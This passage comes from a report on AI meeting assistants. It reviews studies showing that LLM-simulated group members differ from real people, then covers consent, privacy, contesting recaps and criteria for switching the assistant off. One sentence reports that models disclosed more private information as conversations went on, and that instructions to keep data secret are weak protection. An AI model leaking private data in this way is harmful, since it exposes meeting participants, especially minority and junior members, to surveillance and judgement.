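A model can play 440 people overnight, but simulated groups can give different results from human ones. Shao and colleagues reran the city task with one model playing all five members. In human groups, the AI facilitator had added 2.9 facts to the discussion. In simulated groups, it added 1.02 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the members and 1.39 with a Qwen model, but reduced the number of facts by 1.79 with a Mistral model. Only the Qwen result is within the margin of error of the human one.

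The Claude groups mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without any help, so no facilitator could have added 2.9 more. These simulated members shared almost everything they knew, but the facilitator is meant to help people who don't.

Simulated people are also unrealistic in ways that matter for minorities. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person, using that person's age, personality and other traits. The models gave too many neutral answers and mostly too few extreme ones. The simulated opinions changed more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. A simulated group will therefore tend to lack a member who holds a strong view and won't change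 it.

The models did better when they knew each person's real starting opinion, and five of the six then showed no consistent bias in one direction. Without those opinions, they failed, even when given descriptions of people's traits. Describing traits can also encourage stereotypes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, covers a study of 3,200 people from 16 identity groups that tested whether models misrepresent these groups and make their members too alike. The claim in that study's title is that models can "harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups".

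Simulated teams can still be informative about some things. The same review describes an experiment in which people led both teams of AI agents and teams of humans, and their results in the two settings had a correlation of 0.81. But agreement with human results is easy to overrate when the human effect is small. Shao and colleagues re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments and found that 58 predicted effects were close enough to the real ones to count as matches. For 42 of those 58, a forecast of no effect would also have matched.

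Simulation results also depend on the model and the prompt, as *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) notes. Simulations are most useful for preparing a trial. They can expose software faults before people take part, and *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to check whether different kinds of people would understand a survey question in the same way. They can also suggest what to test. In *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026), larger meetings moved simulated groups further towards the majority, even though each pair of members had the same amount of contact. It is worth checking whether this happens with people before a company takes an assistant tested on groups of three and uses it in meetings of twelve.

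### Consent, privacy and surveillance

After the trial, the assistant will keep producing data about who speaks, who disagrees and whose points others ignore. The team needs this data to check whether the assistant is fair, but a manager could also use it to identify who causes trouble. The recommendations here are judgements, since the experiments above involved paid volunteers who would never meet the researchers again.

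People should know before a meeting what the assistant records, who can see it and when the team will delete it. Agreement means little if the manager asks for it in front of everyone, because people may agree for the same reasons the receptionist agreed to the date. Asking each person privately works better. If anyone refuses, the assistant should stay off for the whole meeting, without anyone announcing who refused.

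Scoring individuals is the greatest danger. Once staff learn that the assistant counts their turns, some will talk more to improve their numbers, and a quiet person may worry that the count will be used in a performance review. The assistant would then add to the pressure it was supposed to relieve. It is safer to show each person only their own figures, give the team only totals, and rule out any use in appraisals. The recordings and figures also need an early deletion date.

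Reporting minority members' answers separately can compromise their privacy. In a group of five with one dissenter, the average for "minority members" is one person's answer. The team can combine results from many meetings and publish nothing until the figure covers at least ten people. A single small team may never reach that number. In that case, someone outside the chain of command should collect the answers and report only whether there is a problem.

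The assistant should not have access to the scores while it is talking to the group. Yang and colleagues found that models disclosed more private information as conversations went on, so telling it to keep them secret is weak protection. Ordinary software can store the scores separately and pass on only what the assistant needs, such as the fact that one question has gone unanswered.

### Contesting the record

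Members also need a way to challenge the record after the meeting, when colleagues have begun to rely on it. A complaint about a recap should go to someone other than the person who benefits from the mistake. The correction should go to everyone who received the original and to any AI system that has stored it.

Some errors are easier to correct during the meeting. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that lets people tell the assistant when it has credited a remark to the wrong person. The software commonly joins a short remark to a longer one by someone else. Changing the name on the whole passage would create a new error, so the system changes only the part the person pointed out. This matters for quiet members, whose remarks are often short.

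Corrections to the assistant's recaps are useful data. If most come from junior staff, the assistant probably misrepresents junior staff more often. If none do, the recaps may be accurate or junior staff may be afraid to complain, and only a private survey can show which.

### When to switch the assistant off

To know whether the assistant is still helping, the team needs to compare meetings with and without it. The team can leave the assistant off in a random quarter of its meetings and ask the same private questions after all of them. The team should also agree in advance on what would make it stop using the assistant, because people find reasons to keep a tool they have already paid for. The following rules are a starting point.

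| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The assistant reveals a private message or its sender | Switch it off at once and tell the people affected |
| Someone uses participation data to judge a colleague | Stop collecting the data and delete what exists |
| For the second time in a month, a recap records agreement that a member denies | Have a person take the notes until the team finds the cause |
| Minority members feel less safe, or others take up fewer of their points, than in meetings without the assistant | Turn off the features that post during discussions, then compare again |
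| People move sensitive discussions to places the assistant can't reach | Switch it off and ask privately what they are avoiding |
| The supplier changes the model | Pause the recaps until the team has rerun its swap tests |

Any member should be able to pause the assistant without giving a reason. A manager could abuse this by pausing it just as someone starts to object, so someone in the room should take notes by hand, including any objections, until the assistant is back on.
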